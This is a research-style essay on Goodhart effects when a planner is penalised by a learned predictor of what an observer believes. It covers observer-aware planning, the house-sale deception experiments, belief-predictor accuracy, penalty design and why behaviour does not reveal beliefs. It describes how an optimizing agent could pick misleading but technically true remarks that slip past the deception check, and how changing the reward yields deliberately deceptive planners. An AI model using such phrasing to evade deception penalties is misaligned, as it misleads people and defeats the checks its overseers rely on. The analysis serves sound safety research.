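# Goodhart effects when planners optimize against learned models of human belief

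## Planning against a model of what an observer believes

An AI system that chooses its own behaviour can mislead the people who watch it or talk to it. One proposed remedy is to give the system a model that predicts what a person will come to believe, and to penalise any plan that the model predicts will leave the person with a false belief. Developers train this model on data, so it makes mistakes, and a system that searches through many plans may choose one whose effect on the person's beliefs the model predicts wrongly. Researchers call failures of this kind Goodhart effects, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

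The planner is the system that chooses what to do. It scores possible courses of action and carries out the highest-scoring one it finds. The comparison can happen at the moment of action, as in a chess program, or earlier, in training, when an algorithm strengthens behaviour that scored well. A policy is the resulting rule for what to do in each situation. The observer is the person whose beliefs the planner's behaviour may change.

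A simulated house sale in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) shows how that change happens. One language model plays a seller who wants a buyer to come to a showing, and another plays the buyer. The seller's private instructions list the true features of the house. In one exchange, the buyer asks about the size and the seller answers that the house is quite spacious, when it is small.

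The house is represented as a list of yes-or-no facts, and each remark by the seller affirms a fact, denies it or leaves it out. The buyer starts with a probability for each fact and revises it by Bayes' rule, assuming that whatever the seller states is true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε. Suppose the buyer gives a house this small a one-in-five chance of having a garage, and let ε be 0.05. If the seller says there is a garage, the buyer's probability rises to (0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8), or about 0.83. If the seller says there is none, it drops to about 0.01. If the seller doesn't mention a garage, it stays at 0.2, though a less trusting buyer might wonder why the seller skipped the subject.

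### Planners that take the observer into account

Nonverbal behaviour also changes beliefs. A self-driving car that races up to a crosswalk and stops at the last moment may be safe, but the pedestrian cannot know that. Miura and Zilberstein use this case to introduce what they call observer-aware planning in *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (2021).

The observer-aware Markov decision process extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of acting step by step under chance. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step, which ordinarily depends only on the state and the action. The observer-aware version adds a set of types (goals, intentions or abilities that the agent might have) and a function B that turns the history of states and actions into the probability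 the observer is assumed to give each type. The reward then depends on those probabilities as well. In the car example, the types are "aware of the pedestrian" and "not aware". A car that earns reward when the pedestrian believes it is aware starts braking at once.

The function B operates on one action at a time. In a maze with goals A and B, Miura and Zilberstein's model of the observer gives a first step south a probability of about 0.08 if the agent is heading for goal A and 0.05 if it is heading for goal B. An observer who starts undecided and sees that step should therefore assign goal A a probability of about 0.6. An agent planning to make its goal obvious will take a detour to produce this shift in belief.

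The same planning method produces deceptive agents when the reward is changed. An agent can earn reward for raising the observer's belief in a false goal, or for keeping the observer as uncertain as possible. In the second case, the reward has to include some progress on the task, because otherwise the agent could just stand still. A later paper, *Observer-Aware Planning with Implicit and Explicit Communication* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2024), also lets the agent send messages and makes its reward a weighted mix of task reward and belief reward. One of its examples is a robot arm that sorts rubbish. When a bottle lands in the wrong bin, the observer can't tell whether the arm slipped or the robot misclassified the bottle, so the robot may accept a small penalty to announce which bin it meant.

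A more general model lets the planner be unsure how the observer thinks. It extends the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which an agent cannot see the state and acts on a probability distribution over states. A standard example is a game with two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a prize. The reward is −100 for meeting the tiger, 10 for finding the prize and −1 for listening for a growl. A player with one move left who is 90 per cent sure that a door is safe expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1 from opening it, the same as from listening. A player who is more than 90 per cent sure opens the door. Someone who wanted the player to meet the tiger would therefore only need to make the player more than 90 per cent sure that the tiger's door is safe.

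*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; journal version 2005) adds a second agent to the planning problem. Each state in its interactive POMDP combines the state of the physical world with a model of the other agent. That model may include the other agent's beliefs, including its beliefs about the first agent, and so on. For example, a seller has a view of how far the buyer trusts sellers, and the buyer may have a view of that view. With unlimited nesting, the optimal plan can be computed only in the limit, so the paper also defines a version that stops at a finite depth. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses such a model for a deceiver and a victim. False beliefs hurt the victim by making it misjudge the value of its own actions. The paper measures this harm as the gap between the victim's expected reward and what it could expect if it saw through the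 deception.

The observer-aware process simplifies the interactive POMDP by assuming a passive observer who sees every state and action and forms beliefs in a way the planner knows. The planner also sees the full state, and its reward depends on the observer only through the observer's belief, so the planner has no uncertainty about the observer.

The most doubtful of these assumptions is that the planner knows how the observer thinks. B is an assumed belief, and nothing in the formalism compares it with what a real pedestrian thinks. Miura and Zilberstein themselves urge care here. Most formulas for B come from settings where the acting agent does not know that anyone is watching. An observer who suspects manipulation may read a step towards one goal as evidence for the other, in which case a planner with the wrong B would shift the observer's belief in the opposite direction from the one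 it predicts. Their 2021 paper lists tests with human subjects as future work.

Even the simplified problem is PSPACE-complete when the observer follows Bayes' rule, so nobody expects a fast algorithm for every case. Planners therefore use sampling. They simulate many possible futures and spend more computation on the promising ones.

### What counts as deception

Deception here means causing a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. This is close to the dictionary definition, "to cause to believe what is false", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* criticizes as too broad. In its example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on Lewis and the Christians, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis. Steffi has deceived him by the dictionary definition. Some philosophers accept that result, but many others,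 including Thomas Carson and Jennifer Saul, hold that deceiving requires intent and use "mislead" for the wider class.

Writers on AI also disagree about whether deception requires intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) grants that a purely behavioural definition is useful for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain a model's behaviour, since a model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training data favoured it, not because it chose a falsehood for its effect. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), an agent with no beliefs can't really mislead anyone, and the concern about scheming systems is about their intentions. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) doesn't require intent, but it does require that the person's resulting action benefit the system, at least potentially.

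*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) describes a test for intent, due to Ward and colleagues, that doesn't require looking inside a machine. An agent intends an outcome if some other policy would have suited it just as well had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose the seller hints at a garage that doesn't exist. If the seller would have been just as happy to leave out the hint had the buyer believed in the garage anyway, the seller intended the false belief. If the hint slipped out while the seller was describing the driveway, the seller probably didn't intend it.

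That distinction matters a good deal for blame and for predicting what a system will do next, but less for a penalty on false beliefs. A buyer who drives across town to see a garage that isn't there wastes an afternoon in both cases. The broad definition also covers silence and true statements that imply falsehoods, which a search for false statements would miss. There is some evidence that people judge deception this way. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 annotators to rate how deceptive 60 dialogues were. A measure of how far the listener's beliefs had moved from the truth correlated with the ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. The sample is small, but the difference is in the expected direction.

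The price of the broad definition is that a planner pays for honest mistakes, and for misunderstandings that are mostly the observer's own doing.

### True state, actual belief, predicted belief

Write s for the true state, meaning all the facts about which the observer could be right or wrong, including facts about the planner itself. Write b for what the observer actually believes after seeing plan π. The belief predictor is a learned model that takes the planner's behaviour and outputs an estimate of that belief, b̂. The falsity F(b, s) is the distance between a belief and the true state, and it is zero when the belief is accurate. For yes-or-no facts one can simply add up the gaps, so a buyer who gives probability 0.83 to a garage that does not exist has a falsity of 0.83 on that point. The planner then looks for the plan with the highest score

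U(π) − λF(b̂, s),

where U(π) measures how well the plan does its task and λ sets how heavily predicted falsity counts. Penalties in actual use vary in their details, for instance in whether the planner pays for misconceptions that the observer already had.

The score contains b̂ but not b. An example with invented numbers shows what can follow. The house has no garage, so s = 0 and the falsity is the probability that the buyer assigns to there being a garage. U is the probability that the buyer comes to the showing, and λ is 1. The seller can choose among three statements, the last of which is true because the previous owner had no car.

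| What the seller says | U(π) | Predicted b̂ | Score | Actual b | Score if b were known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is no garage." | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| "There is a garage." | 0.70 | 0.83 | −0.13 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| "The last owner never had to park on the street." | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The penalty works on the plain lie but fails on the remark about parking. The predictor detects no claim about a garage in that remark and leaves the buyer's probability at 0.20, while real buyers conclude that there is one. The planner therefore picks the remark. This is a missed deception, a plan that makes the observer's actual belief false while the predictor shows little or no falsity.

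For a distance like this one, the triangle inequality gives F(b, s) ≤ F(b̂, s) + F(b, b̂), so actual falsity is at most the predicted falsity plus the predictor's error. For the parking remark, that is 0.80 ≤ 0.20 + 0.60. A low penalty is therefore reassuring only if the predictor is accurate on the plan that the planner chose. High average accuracy over unselected plans is not enough.

Readers can easily lose track of which belief a study has measured. In the dialogues of Abdulhai and colleagues, the buyer was a language model, and a separate language model inferred the buyer's beliefs from the transcript. For questions about human buyers, those inferred beliefs are a b̂, a model's estimate of what a person would believe.

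### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, quote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure too far is useless for the real goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. For the planner, the measure is predicted falsity and the goal is low actual falsity.

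Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimization causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They sort the effects into four variants, here with examples about belief:

- Regressional: selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors, so the sales pitch with the lowest predicted falsity out of a hundred is probably one that the predictor has flattered.
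- Extremal: optimization reaches cases where the old relationship no longer holds, such as a forty-page disclosure, accurate in every line, when the predictor learned from short chats.
- Causal: the planner acts on the measure without touching the goal, as when a seller gets the buyer to tick a box marked "I understand" and the predictor takes ticked boxes as a sign of understanding.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, like a seller who knows how the predictor works and words a false hint to get past it.

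Manheim and Garrabrant say that the regressional effect cannot be avoided. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it seemingly the easiest of the four Goodhart effects to beat, since Bayesian reasoning can discount a suspiciously good measurement in advance. The two claims are compatible, because discounting corrects one's expectations without removing the noise. *Embedded Agency* describes the extremal effect as more worrying, since behaviour can change sharply with little or no warning.

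A planner with a falsity penalty can come close to the adversarial variant without being hostile. In the table, buyers come to the showing because they believe there is a garage, so U is high for exactly the plans that rely on a false belief. The penalty removes the plans whose falsity the predictor detects. Among the rest, the search for a high U favours plans where the predictor underestimated the falsity, and a planner that compares more plans has more chances to find one. It is therefore uncertain whether low predicted falsity still means low actual falsity once the planner has optimized for it.

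## How a belief predictor is built and used to penalize deception

To build a deception check, developers gather data on what observers believe, fit a predictor to the data, compare the predicted belief with the true state to get a falsity score, and subtract that score from the planner's reward. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) followed the same steps for preferences instead of beliefs. Its learned model predicted how a recommender system would change its users' tastes, and training penalized the predicted change. The method requires an assumption about how users choose among the items they see, which is likely to be hard to specify in practice, according to the paper.

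### Data on observers

The most direct data are records of what people believe before and after they see the behaviour. *DeliberationBench* (2026) collected such records for 4,088 conversations between people and language models about policy questions. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average, and participants' answers moved by about one point on a 0-to-10 scale. Most policy questions have no agreed true answer, so such data can be used to train a predictor of b̂ but can't supply the s that a falsity score needs.

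Measuring beliefs only before and after a conversation also doesn't show which remark changed them. Moore (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, therefore asked people for their beliefs repeatedly during a conversation and found that participants fell into two clusters based on how their beliefs changed.

Studies of this kind are expensive, so developers are tempted to use a language model in place of the person. The evidence on how well this works is mostly discouraging. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), four language models predicted how far real people's beliefs had shifted after manipulative conversations. Their predictions correlated with the actual shifts at 0.38 to 0.46. The model with the highest correlation had a root-mean-square error of about 20 points. The shifts had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so guessing the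 average shift every time would have been only slightly worse. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models with people on single arguments and found only slight agreement.

Part of the difficulty in predicting people's beliefs is estimating what they believed initially. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gave models the same comments that human participants had read. Some models came close to the human distribution of final opinions when given each participant's true initial opinion, but all of them failed when they had to simulate the initial opinion as well. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), the best correlation between a model's initial beliefs and a person's was 0.31. Developers should probably ask observers for their initial beliefs when they can.

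### Predictors with a built-in theory of the observer

A structured predictor assumes how a person reasons and learns only a few numbers from data. An example is the model of the house buyer as someone who applies Bayes' rule and takes each stated fact as true with probability 1 − ε. A black-box predictor, typically a neural network, learns the whole mapping from behaviour to belief.

Real people depart from Bayes' rule in fairly regular ways, and economists have formulas for some of them. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, use several. In Grether's rule, the observer's belief in a state ω after a message m is proportional to

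P(m | ω)^q × b₀(ω)^p,

where b₀ is the belief beforehand. Setting both exponents to 1 gives Bayes' rule. A value of p below 1 describes someone who neglects prior probabilities, and a value of q below 1 describes someone who underreacts to evidence.

Bayes' rule raised the buyer's belief from 0.2 to 0.83 after the seller claimed a garage. With q at 0.5, the buyer reaches only 0.52, and with p at 0.5 and q at 1, the buyer reaches 0.90. Affine distortion instead moves the buyer part of the way from a reference belief to the Bayesian answer. If the reference is the prior and the buyer moves halfway, the result is 0.51. This is so close to 0.52 that a developer could hardly tell from this one exchange which rule an underreacting buyer follows.

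Cheng and colleagues fitted Grether's rule to judges' verdicts in 56,623 historical cases at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, then instructed language models to judge by the fitted rule. Stronger models given the rule matched the real verdicts more often than those given a description of the judge's persona, by roughly 5 to 9 per cent. Structure also helps in conversation, where Moore's Bayesian listener scored 81 for human-likeness, against 80 for a human reference and 64 for language models that were only told to play the person.

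A belief predictor makes larger errors when the updating rule it assumes is wrong. Cheng and colleagues trained three small language models to follow Grether's rule and tested them on rules they had not seen. The models did best on Bayes' rule, which Grether's rule closely resembles, and worst on motivated updating, in which people weigh accuracy against staying close to what they already believe. Training reduced the average error across the unseen rules, but the error was still between 0.18 and 0.25 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. An error of that size could hide much of the effect of a misleading remark.

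### Structured and black-box predictors in a driving task

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz et al., 2019) compared the two kinds of predictor in simulated human-robot interaction. The predictors output a driver's actions, not beliefs, but the planner uses them in the same way. A robot car drives in the middle of a three-lane road, with a human-driven car behind it and trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. The robot does best by merging into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. If the predictor doesn't predict that the human will slow down, the robot waits for the human to pass and loses time.

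The structured predictor modeled the driver as maximizing a weighted sum of known concerns, such as making progress and keeping clear of other cars, and as able to see the robot's plan. It learned only the weights. The black-box predictor was a neural network that took the recent history and the robot's plan as input and predicted the driver's next moves. Both started with data from a human driving alone.

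In the first experiment the simulated driver matched the structured predictor's assumptions exactly. A robot using that predictor could merge in front from the start, because a driver who dislikes collisions must react to a car pulling in. The black-box predictor's training data contained no reactions, so its robot waited. Recordings of the driver near a robot moving at constant speed didn't help, since the reactions in them were too mild.

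Retraining on data from the robot's own driving did not help either. The robot never tried to merge, so it collected no data on what happens when it does. The black-box predictor performed as well as the structured one only after the researchers supplied data from a robot that already drove optimally, and it needed about ten times as much data.

This trap would affect only one of the two kinds of error in a deception check. If the predictor wrongly expects a harmless remark to mislead people, the planner avoids the remark, so no data arrive to correct the mistake. If the predictor wrongly expects a misleading remark to be harmless, the planner will use it, and the mistake will show up only if somebody measures what real listeners believe.

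Swamy and colleagues then broke the structured predictor's assumptions in eight ways. For example, they altered drivers to have blind spots, look only one step ahead, panic when a car came close behind, or try to stay in front of the robot. The structured predictor still did better with little data. With more data, the black-box predictor matched it in most cases but never did better.

With the aggressive driver, the structured predictor did better because two mistakes cancelled out, not because its predictions were better. It wrongly expected the driver, who wanted to stay in front, to yield, so the robot merged. The robot's planner also looked only a few steps ahead, too few to include the later benefit of merging. The researchers warn that in other tasks the two mistakes might compound instead, and they expect black-box predictors to do better in general once they have enough data of the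 right kind.

Such mistakes matter more with a belief penalty. The robot's reward depended on where the cars ended up, so a wrong prediction could still lead to a good result. In U(π) − λF(b̂, s), the predicted belief b̂ is part of the score, so an error in it can change the score directly. The driving evidence also comes entirely from simulated people in one task. It supports using structured predictors when data are scarce, or when the planner will behave in ways the data do not cover, provided the structure is roughly right.

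### Belief misalignment

The closest working example of the whole pipeline is the simulated house sale by Abdulhai and colleagues. Its falsity score is a metric called belief misalignment. If the seller makes n remarks, b̂₀ is the buyer's predicted belief before the first remark and b̂ₙ the predicted belief after the last, then

belief misalignment = [F(b̂ₙ, s) − F(b̂₀, s)] / n,

where F adds up the buyer's errors over five features of the house. In one of the paper's examples the house has no garage and no basement, and the buyer begins by believing in both. The seller corrects both errors in the course of three remarks. Falsity drops from 2 to 0, and the score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. A positive score means that the buyer ended up with more errors than before.

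The paper uses two predictors. The Bayesian buyer with its 1 − ε is part of the formal model, which the researchers use to estimate utilities. To compute the metric, they instead ask a black-box language model for its best guess at the listener's beliefs, given as a single integer for each answer.

The paper is inconsistent about which model guesses the listener's beliefs. Its main text describes a separate model that has the dialogue and the listener's private information, while an appendix uses the judge model, which also knows the true features of the house. The difference could matter because a model that knows there is no garage might assume that the buyer knows this too, which would make the penalty too small. *Mind or Message?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem. It had language models read transcripts of negotiations over five issues and name the issue that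 one negotiator cared about most. A model with a private stake matching that negotiator's was right 66.6 per cent of the time. Its accuracy fell to 51.6 per cent when the stake was inverted and the transcript left unchanged, which suggests that the model was partly reporting its own preferences.

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the metric with four others on 60 dialogues that 20 annotators rated from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness. The dialogues came in equal numbers from the house sale, a nutritionist advising a patient, a charity appeal and a bargaining game.

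| Metric | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | Increase in the listener's errors | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | Size of the changes in belief, in any direction | 0.738 |
| Deception count | Share of remarks that a judge model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | Share of remarks that the judge model calls false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | The judge model's average rating from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

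The two metrics based on beliefs rank highest. The gap between them is small for a sample of 60. If the dialogues count as independent observations, the 95 per cent interval around 0.788 runs from roughly 0.67 to 0.87. Deceptive regret, which doesn't take truth into account at all, does nearly as well.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that the annotators rated how deceptive a conversation was, and nobody measured what they or anyone else came to believe from it. The correlation of 0.788 therefore supports belief misalignment as a summary of what people call deceptive, but it does not measure the gap between b̂ and b.

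Another result in the paper gives some reason to worry about that gap. The researchers varied the seller's instructions in the house sale, including one to lie about the house's features and one to be honest about them. Five of the eight models produced higher belief misalignment when told to be honest than when told to lie. The difference was largest for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which scored 0.75 with the honest instruction and 0.47 with the instruction to lie. The researchers suggest that safety training overrides the instruction to lie, and that models told to be honest overcompensate with disclaimers. Another possible explanation is that the belief reader misjudges these dialogues. Only data on what human buyers believe could settle which explanation is right.

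### Training a seller against the metric

Abdulhai and colleagues then used the metric to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the house sale. They trained it on about 9,700 dialogue pairs and tested it on 2,400 others. Their main algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that changes the model in small steps towards higher reward. They also tried KTO, which learns from examples marked as good or bad, and supervised training, in which the model imitates existing dialogues.

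| Seller | Belief misalignment | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Instruction-tuned model | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Supervised training | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Supervised training on filtered dialogues | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| KTO, for task reward only | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| KTO, for task reward and low misalignment | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| PPO, for low misalignment | 0.11 | 0.40 |

PPO reduced belief misalignment by 77.6 per cent, from the instruction-tuned model's 0.49 to 0.11. Task reward was about a quarter lower, at 0.40 against 0.53, although the paper describes this as no significant sacrifice. Training for honesty may not explain the whole loss, because the seller trained with KTO for task reward alone also ended at 0.40. Supervised training on filtered dialogues seems to offer a better trade-off. It cut misalignment by about half from the instruction-tuned model's level with almost no loss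 of task reward, though the paper does not explain how the filter worked.

The 77.6 per cent is a reduction in a rescaled score, so it is a poor measure of how many false beliefs disappeared. Raw scores in the house sale run from about −1 to 0.5, and the researchers rescale them to lie between 0 and 1 without giving the formula. If the rescaling is linear between those ends, a seller who leaves the buyer's beliefs unchanged gets about 0.67. On that reading, even the instruction-tuned model, which scored 0.49, left buyers better informed on average than they had been, and PPO improved on that.

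The test also uses the same predictor as the training, with a language model's guess at the buyer's beliefs producing both the reward and the final grade. New dialogues can show that the seller learned something more general than a set of memorized answers, but a seller could score well on them either by becoming honest or by learning phrasings that mislead buyers without misleading the predictor. In the notation used here, the experiment shows that training lowered F(b̂, s), but it did not measure b.

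Human ratings of the trained seller's dialogues could have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the paper has none. Its only human ratings, including those in the appendices, are of the 60 dialogues used to compare metrics. The project page of Abdulhai and colleagues reports no others, and neither does the abstract of *Deception in Dialogue*, the version of the paper listed for ICLR 2026.

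PPO may have had little incentive to exploit the belief reader in this way. The methods section describes a reward that combines task success with a deception penalty, but the paper labels the PPO result "min-deception", which suggests that the penalty was the whole reward. If so, the seller gained nothing from a visit and had no reason to create a false belief about a garage. The pressure to deceive in ways the belief reader misses should be strongest when U and −λF(b̂, s) conflict. In the table, only the KTO seller trained on both terms clearly faced that conflict, and it reached 0.29.

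### Designing the penalty

Belief misalignment penalizes the seller for the increase in the falsity of the buyer's beliefs instead of the final amount. Subtracting the initial falsity, F(b̂₀, s), doesn't change the ranking of plans within a given conversation, because the seller can't change what the buyer believed beforehand. The penalty still seems fairer with the subtraction, since the buyer may arrive with misconceptions that are not the seller's fault.

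Dividing by n does change the ranking. If a lie gives the buyer one new false belief, it adds 1/4 to the score in a conversation with four remarks and only 1/10 in a conversation with ten. A seller could therefore reduce the penalty by talking longer. The paper does not report whether the trained seller did this. A developer could avoid the problem by not dividing by n.

The starting belief also matters if the planner is penalized for increases in F but not rewarded for corrections, so that the penalty is the larger of zero and F(b̂ₙ, s) − F(b̂₀, s). The seller then doesn't have to explain every feature of the house to every buyer, but also isn't penalized for leaving a misconception alone, which is one way that silence can go unpenalized. Errors in b̂₀ can now distort the penalty too. If the predictor wrongly assumes that the buyer already believed the house had a garage, a hint that creates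 this belief seems to change nothing, and the seller isn't penalized for it. Language models have been poor at guessing people's initial opinions, which is a practical argument against this version unless the developer can ask the buyer first.

A developer can also choose between a penalty and a threshold. A threshold lets the planner maximize U(π) among plans with F(b̂, s) ≤ c, for some limit c. With a penalty, a sufficiently useful lie still scores higher than the truth. In the garage example, the plain lie scores higher than the plain truth whenever λ is below about 0.49. A threshold of 0.25 rules out the lie, however useful, because its predicted falsity is 0.83.

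A threshold gives the planner no incentive to reduce predicted falsity any further once it is below c, so the planner will tend to pick useful plans just under c, where a small prediction error decides whether a plan passes. If the buyer arrives with a stubborn misconception, every plan may exceed the threshold, and the developer has to specify what happens then. The remark about parking, which got past the penalty, also passes the threshold because its predicted falsity is only 0.20. Some methods try to remove the planner's incentive to influence beliefs instead of penalizing false ones.

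Using more than one listener can help with the parking remark. Suppose the predictor contains a population of buyers. Four in five take the remark literally and stay at 0.20, while one in five infers a garage and goes to 0.80. Average falsity rises to 0.32, and with λ at 1 the remark scores 0.28. The plain truth scores 0.29, so the planner now chooses it, though narrowly. Penalizing the worst-off listener instead of the average would widen the margin, but it would let one overly suspicious or gullible simulated buyer block harmless remarks.

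The simulated buyers have to differ in ways that affect what they come to believe. Varying the rule by which they update their beliefs seems more promising than varying their demographics or personalities. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* found that demographic and personality traits had little effect on how people's beliefs changed, although some models changed their simulated beliefs according to traits such as agreeableness or ethnicity. A hundred simulated buyers of different ages and temperaments might therefore all miss the same hint.

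Cheng and colleagues tested that kind of variety in persuaders, training small models to argue the prosecution's case before simulated courts. Training against a mixture of updating rules produced 2.5 to 12 per cent more belief change than training against Bayesian courts alone, even when the listener was GPT-5-mini, a model outside the training population. A deception check could benefit from the same variety. But the experiment rewarded belief change whether or not it brought the court closer to the truth, so a planner trained on a varied population may also become better at misleading people in ways the falsity score doesn't detect.

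## Why behaviour does not reveal beliefs and rationality separately

Surveys of what people believe are expensive, so a developer may instead train a belief predictor on plentiful records of what people do, such as purchases, clicks and visits. The predictor can fit these records almost perfectly and still be wrong about what people believe, because actions also depend on what people want and how well they choose.

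Take a person who decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Let p be the chance of rain that the person believes in, L the loss from getting wet and c the cost of carrying the umbrella. Carrying it avoids an expected loss of pL at a cost of c. Under Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that people choose better options more often, the log-odds of carrying it (the natural logarithm of the odds) are

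β(pL − c).

The parameter β sets how reliably the person chooses the better option. At zero, they are equally likely to pick either option. At high values they nearly always pick the better one, and at negative values they tend to pick the worse one. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.25 and we measure falsity as the distance between p and 0.25.

| Person | β | p | L | c | Log-odds | Falsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
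| Ann | 1 | 0.50 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Ben | 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Carl | 2 | 0.25 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dina | −1 | 0.50 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |

All four carry the umbrella on about 73 per cent of mornings. Ann takes it because she overestimates the chance of rain. Ben is right about the chance of rain but has an expensive coat. Carl has a cheaper coat than Ben and chooses more reliably. Dina also overestimates the chance of rain. Even at her estimate, the umbrella is more trouble to her than it is worth, but she usually takes it anyway.

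A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely. Here p is not identifiable, since observing a thousand more mornings would only make the estimate of 73 per cent more precise. More varied data help a little. If all four put on coats that double the loss from getting wet, Carl's log-odds rise to 4 and Dina's fall to −1, which distinguishes them from the others. Ann's and Ben's both rise to 3. Their choices depend on p and L only through the product, which is 2 in both cases, so no change in the coat or the umbrella will distinguish Ann from Ben.

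Now suppose an umbrella seller's weather app has told Ann that there is a 50% chance of rain. A predictor that explains her behaviour with Ben's numbers outputs b̂ = 0.25. The predicted falsity is zero, so the app receives no penalty, though Ann's actual falsity is 0.25. The predictor has missed the deception, and testing it on more of Ann's mornings would not expose the error.

### Separating what a person wants from how they choose

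Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the problem is general. Let h be a person's policy, R the reward function that describes what the person wants, and D the decision procedure, biases included, that turns those wants into behaviour (the paper calls D the planner). Suppose an AI system already knows h completely, so further observation would add nothing. Its task is to find the R and D that produced h, and a pair fits if D(R) = h.

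The first result is that every reward function fits the observed behaviour h, because any reward function R can be paired with a decision procedure that ignores R and always outputs h. Someone who carries an umbrella might want to stay dry, want to get wet or want nothing at all, depending on which decision procedure we assume they use. Whatever a system does to serve this person, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the system's shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible.

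Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out ones that seem contrived, such as a procedure that ignores what the person wants. Researchers usually rule out contrived explanations this way, as when they choose the smooth curve among the many that pass through a given set of points. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

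1. Take the simplest pair that fits. Applying D to R gives h, so a program for the pair needs only a few more symbols to output h.
2. A few further symbols turn h into a degenerate pair. One describes a person who wants nothing and acts by rote. Another describes someone who gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what h prescribes and 0 for anything else, and who always takes the larger immediate reward. A third reverses both the reward and the choice.
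3. Each degenerate pair is therefore among the simplest that fit, to within a few symbols.
4. The true pair is probably much longer. It would have to specify, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what someone will pay, and why the shift is bigger for chocolate than for wine.

Step 4 is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out that people's judgments of what is rational vary between cultures and even within one person, and that centuries of work on human rationality have produced no simple rule for the split. I find no comparable gap in their argument about signs, which doesn't depend on step 4.

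Suppose we take the true pair, negate its reward, and replace its procedure with one that treats any reward as the old one treated its negative. The two changes cancel, so the behaviour is still h. Applied to Ann, they give an agent with β = −1, L = −4 and c = −1, who behaves as Ann does but would love to get wet and keeps choosing wrongly. Two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program, so we cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

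Both results depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is a single symbol, but only if they already knew the true pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider measures that count a program's running time, and the degenerate pairs are still among the simplest.

### Adding unknown beliefs

Armstrong and Mindermann count false beliefs among the human limitations in D, along with forgetfulness and short-sighted planning. A deception check has to identify the belief separately, so the behaviour h now depends on three unknowns, the procedure D, the belief b and the reward R, with h = D(b, R). The first result still applies, because a procedure that produces h regardless of b and R is consistent with any belief.

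Assuming that people are rational no longer helps much either. With β and c both fixed at 1 in the umbrella example, any belief p above zero still produces log-odds of 1 if L is 2/p. Someone who gives rain a one-in-a-hundred chance behaves just like Ann if their loss from getting wet is 200.

In a poker example from the same paper, a single call fits opposite beliefs about an opponent's cards. Alice has a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. If she wants money, she has probably trusted the odds and believes Bob's hand is weaker. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has trusted his confidence and believes he has the tens.

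Economists also face this problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields that infer what people want from what they do, the first in economics and the second in machine learning. According to the survey, researchers can recover beliefs from choices if they know the rewards, or rewards if they assume that the beliefs are correct. A deception check can't assume that the beliefs are correct, because it exists to find out whether they are.

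Even β can be interpreted in more than one way. Rawat and Rust show that economics and inverse reinforcement learning arrive at the same formula for choice probabilities. Economists derive it by assuming that people always take their best option, for reasons the researcher sees only in part. Ann, for example, may leave the umbrella at home because her arm hurts. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning derive it by building a preference for varying one's actions into the model. A low fitted β could therefore mean that Ann is careless, or that she has good reasons nobody recorded.

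### Whether predicting behaviour is enough

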